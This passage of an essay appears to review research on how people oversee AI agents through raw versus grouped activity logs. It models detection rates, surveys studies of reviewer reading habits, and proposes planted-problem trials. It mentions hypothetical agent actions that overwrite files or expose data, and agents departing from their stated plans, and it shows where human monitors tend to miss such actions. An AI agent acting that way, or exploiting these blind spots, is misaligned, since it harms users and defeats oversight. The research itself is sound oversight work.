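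The confidence rating and the factual questions concerned different things, which limits the comparison. Someone may know that the agent opened a network port and still misjudge whether that was safe. The study also included no harmless runs, so it can't show whether people would be rightly confident about one.

A rise in overall accuracy can also be misleading. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was right. When the model was right and gave no sources, people's accuracy was 78.2% with an explanation and 67.2% without one. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy to 17.2%. The effect of explanations on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right.

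A grouped log could make people more accurate overall without making the runs they accept more likely to be sound. Suppose that one run in ten is faulty, and that people accept 80% of sound runs and 40% of faulty ones with a raw log, but 90% and 50% with a grouped log. Their overall accuracy rises from 78% to 86%, while the chance that a run they accept is sound falls slightly, from 94.7% to 94.2%. The gain in accuracy therefore gives them no reason to feel surer when they accept a run.

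## Whether users open the groups and read the details

Users who already feel sure about a run have little reason to look at its details. This is a problem for a grouped log in which users must open a step to see its actions. The log contains every action in the raw log, but users who open only "Collect invoices" and "Send to accountant" won't see that the agent replaced a file, because that action is under "Move to Accounts".

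### The chance of catching a problem

The chance that a user catches a problem in such a log is

P(catch) = o × r + (1 − o) × l

Here o is the chance that the user opens the group containing the problem, r is the chance that they recognize the problem after opening the group, and l is the chance that they recognize it from the label if the group stays closed.

Suppose that 40% of users open "Move to Accounts", and 70% of them realize that "Replace" destroyed a file. Of the users who leave the group closed, 5% become suspicious anyway, perhaps because they remember a file in Accounts with the same name. With these invented numbers, the chance is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31. Out of 100 users:

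| | Catch the problem | Miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the group | 28 | 12 |
| Leave it closed | 3 | 57 |

Most people who miss the problem never open the group that contains action 7. Highlighting that action inside the group could help only the 12 who opened the group and overlooked it. If the highlight raised r to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 31% to 39%. Getting 80% of users to open the group would raise the overall chance to 57%. Changing the label to "Move to Accounts (1 existing file replaced)" would raise it to 58% if the new label led half of the people who left the group closed to catch the problem.

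Users who open only some groups may miss the ones that matter if the labels don't suggest which those are. A user who opens one of three steps at random has a 1 in 3 chance of opening the one that matters, and one who opens four of 40 has a 1 in 10 chance.

Researchers can also easily overestimate r, because people who open a group are probably more careful than people who don't. Suppose half of users are careful, open the group 70% of the time and then recognize the problem 80% of the time. The other half open it 10% of the time and then recognize the problem 30% of the time. Among the people who open the group, 74% recognize the problem, but if everyone saw the group already open, only 55% would. Researchers can avoid this error by randomly choosing some participants to see the group already open.

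### What studies should record

Researchers need a record of what each person read to distinguish the 12 people who overlooked the action from the 57 who never saw it. A detection score doesn't show that difference.

| Measure | What it helps explain |
|---|---|
| Groups opened, and when | Whether the faulty action was on the screen before the person gave a verdict |
| Time on the faulty action | Whether the person stopped at it or scrolled past |
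| Order of reading | Whether a label led the person to the right group, or they opened every group in turn |
| Return to the raw log | Whether the person checked a suspicion against the original record |

Users may not look at a faulty action even when it is on the screen. Yan and colleagues, who built VibeTrace, used cursor movements to estimate how long eight expert users spent on each panel. Six spent most of their time on the panel showing the agent's actions, and the other two spent more than half of theirs on the conversation. These estimates are useful but rough, because people can read one panel while the cursor rests on another.

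Eye tracking is more precise, and it can show whether people read the way they say they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking study in which code reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions. When code was labelled as a language model's work, developers did not review it more thoroughly overall, but they looked at it for longer and changed how they reviewed it.

Researchers should record both what each person reads and whether that person finds the error. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) comes close. It classified how people reviewed an agent's finished task (checking the output, checking the workflow, or cross-checking) and recorded whether they identified the error. On one task, nobody who used a chat display identified it, compared with two of the six people who used a workflow display. Six people are too few for a reliable comparison, but a larger study with similar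 records could show whether the people who identified the error had read different things from those who missed it.

### How developers review agents at work

The interviews behind *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* suggest that developers often don't read the details. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Participants rarely monitored agents live, and most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning. When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

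- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Trusting the plan matters especially for grouped logs because their step labels resemble a plan. One developer said, "I just look at the plan," and did not care what the agent did in between. A person with this habit would probably read only the three invoice labels, which is risky because an agent can depart from its plan.

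Not everyone reviewed this way. One developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line," because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said "they looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. In the formula, o was 1 for him, but r may have been low.

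These findings rely on participants' descriptions of their habits rather than on direct observation. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had less to read than someone whose agent has worked all night.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent called Cline to write a script to find a particular Excel file and copy data from it. The engineers' experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten. They had no time limit and could scroll back through the conversation. Afterwards, they answered questions without looking at it.

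The engineers paid most attention at the start. Three of them read the plan closely and one skimmed it. While the agent worked, two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title. At the end, they mostly checked whether the Excel file was right. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

The study is very small, and a reviewer doesn't need to remember the number of functions. The engineer who refused to read everything noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until it produced the right result. Checking the output found that kind of error efficiently, but it would not reveal action 9 in the invoice example, because the accountant's link works.

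Users can also ask the agent to check its own work instead of checking it themselves. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar application. The types of developer who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. Users who rely on the agent's reply may never open a group.

### A display of decisions that users could open

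*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what people do during the few minutes an agent takes to respond. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, first interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agent's record illegible, and one who couldn't evaluate it said, "I basically trust it."

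This seems to conflict with the behavior of the 17 developers, who rarely monitored their agents. The difference may be partly in wording, since a person can watch an agent for several minutes without reading much of what it did. The developers' agents also finished small tasks quickly, so there was less to watch.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. While the agent worked, Sidecar listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, such as which formula to use, along with ideas the user might want to explore. Each item was a short line of text. Clicking it opened a card with more detail and supporting evidence, such as the relevant code.

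Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of involvement (of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Median rating of mental demand (of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

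Sidecar displayed 112 items (54 decisions and 58 ideas), and participants opened 45 of them (40%). This figure isn't an estimate of o, because people could learn something from the short text without opening the card, and the average includes many items they had no reason to investigate. A test of detection should measure how often people open the one item that contains a problem.

Pu and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't measure whether participants would catch them. Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. However, many participants also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. A summary can therefore draw people's attention back to the agent's work but away from the original record. If the summary omits a problem, they may be less likely to find it.

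The level of detail also matters. One designer saw valid points about an algorithm in her application but considered them irrelevant because she had deliberately left such choices to the agent. She wanted to know where the application's fonts and spacing came from. A user like her might open a group and still not recognize a technical problem in it.

### What expert users ask for

Expert users often ask for an overview with access to the raw evidence. For *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with five developers for six months to design a tool that compares repeated runs of the same task. The developers wanted to start with a summary, then go through key stages to the original logs. The 12 people interviewed for VibeTrace questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred a display based on observable actions.

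These requests are reasonable because summaries can leave out important problems. In one case study, a developer used InconLens to investigate why an agent had failed to complete an investment task. According to an automatic summary, the agent was stuck in repeated web searches. When she opened the raw log, she found that it was stuck because websites had blocked it with tests meant to keep out bots. During a one-week trial of Atlas, a user concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the record of the agent's decisions showed that it had never retrieved the intended dataset.

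These cases show that people can find important facts in the details, but not how often they look. People who want access to a raw log may not use it. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study, for example, seldom consulted the full log.

The evaluations of these tools mostly did not measure whether users open the groups and read the details. Five experts who had not helped design InconLens tried it in sessions of about 70 minutes. They praised it and reported a low workload, with an average rating of 2.8 out of 7 for mental demand. But one of their assigned tasks was to open the raw log to verify a suspected failure, so the sessions did not test whether they would open it unprompted.

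VibeTrace's eight expert users gave it an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They tended to start with the conversation, use the overview to find a relevant part of the run, and then inspect that part. This is efficient, but it helps only users who have a question to answer. One user opened all three failed actions that VibeTrace had marked in red. In the invoice log, "Replace" and the change of sharing settings didn't fail, so they wouldn't be marked in red.

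Suh and colleagues likewise state that their ratings of Atlas don't establish whether people verify work more accurately, and the DiLLS test had no answer key. High ratings still matter because people won't keep using a display they dislike, but ratings can't be converted into values of o or r.

### Reading in the laboratory and at work

Participants in a laboratory probably read more than they would at work, because the researchers tell them to check something, give them only a few logs, and leave them no other work to do. If they open every group, a test of logs with expandable groups mainly measures whether they recognize the problem.

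In the controlled study of Atlas, participants had a 20-minute demonstration before each 20-minute review, and 13 of 14 preferred Atlas overall. But when six of them then used it freely for about a week, most stayed in the chat and did not find the alternative views of the agent's output on their own.

Lab experiments could also understate how much users read in some cases, because participants don't have to maintain the script afterward. The developer who read every line had to answer for the code in meetings. Pu and colleagues made their sessions more realistic by encouraging participants to do whatever they normally would while waiting, and some answered messages, shopped or browsed lunch menus.

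Defenders of grouped logs can reasonably reply that users won't read raw logs at work either. In a study by Suh and colleagues, 13 of 14 participants said they usually skimmed an agent's output and prioritized what looked important, while only two said they read it from beginning to end. A short summary may therefore protect users better than a complete log if they are more likely to read it.

Two studies provide some evidence for this reply. In the Atlas study, participants often failed to notice abandoned directions in the ordinary log, even though it contained the same ones as the decision tree. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested 48 people on data analysis tasks in which an agent had made choices on the user's behalf. Participants rarely considered the alternatives on their own, but they were less likely to rely on the agent uncritically when a display showed those alternatives.

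Both displays, however, showed the information that the researchers wanted people to notice. A label like "Move to Accounts" doesn't. The difference matters more when people read less, as these invented figures illustrate:

| | Laboratory | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Reach action 7 in the raw log | 90% | 10% |
| Open the right group | 80% | 20% |
| Catch the problem with the raw log | 54% | 6% |
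| Catch it with purpose labels | 57% | 18% |
| Catch it with labels that name side effects | 66% | 54% |

The table is based on the assumption that people recognize the problem 60% of the time when they reach it in the raw log and 70% of the time when they open the group. If they leave the group closed, they catch it 5% of the time with a purpose label and 50% of the time with a label that names the side effect. Under these assumptions, purpose labels are better than a raw log in everyday use because people are more likely to reach the relevant action. If only 5% of users opened the right group, they would catch the problem about 8% of the time with purpose labels, and most of the advantage over the raw log would disappear. Labels that name side effects depend much less on users opening the group, but they work only if the system correctly identifies the side effects that matter.

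### Planting problems in everyday use

To find out how much people read, researchers would have to plant problems among the agent runs they review in their ordinary work. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A company could occasionally give employees jobs that look routine but use copied files and dummy accounts. Overwriting an invoice would then do no harm, and a public link would expose only invented data.

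Employees would need to agree in advance to receive some planted problems over the next month, without being told when. Asking for their agreement gives them a mild warning, but its effect may fade as they return to ordinary work. Employers should not use the results to judge individual employees, or people may read more carefully than usual for fear of failing.

Researchers would randomly assign people to a raw or grouped log and record what they opened. They would also need to give people an easy way to report problems, and to record corrections that users make without reporting them, since some will just restore the file or turn off the link. A problem still unreported after a set time, such as one week, would count as a miss. Reports about runs that had no problems would count as false alarms, although someone would have to check that nothing had gone wrong in those runs.

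Detection rates may be low, so the study would have to be large. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% with 80% power takes 196 independent judgements per format. If each person reviews 20 runs a week for four weeks, and one run each week contains a planted problem, each person contributes four judgements. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, so the study needs 255 judgements, or 64 people, per format.

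Researchers would also have to decide when to reveal the planted problems. Telling people immediately would make them more suspicious of later runs. Waiting until the end of the month avoids this, but is acceptable only if the problems are harmless until then. People who find one may become more careful anyway, so the researchers should analyse each person's first planted problem separately. That analysis would need 196 people per format.
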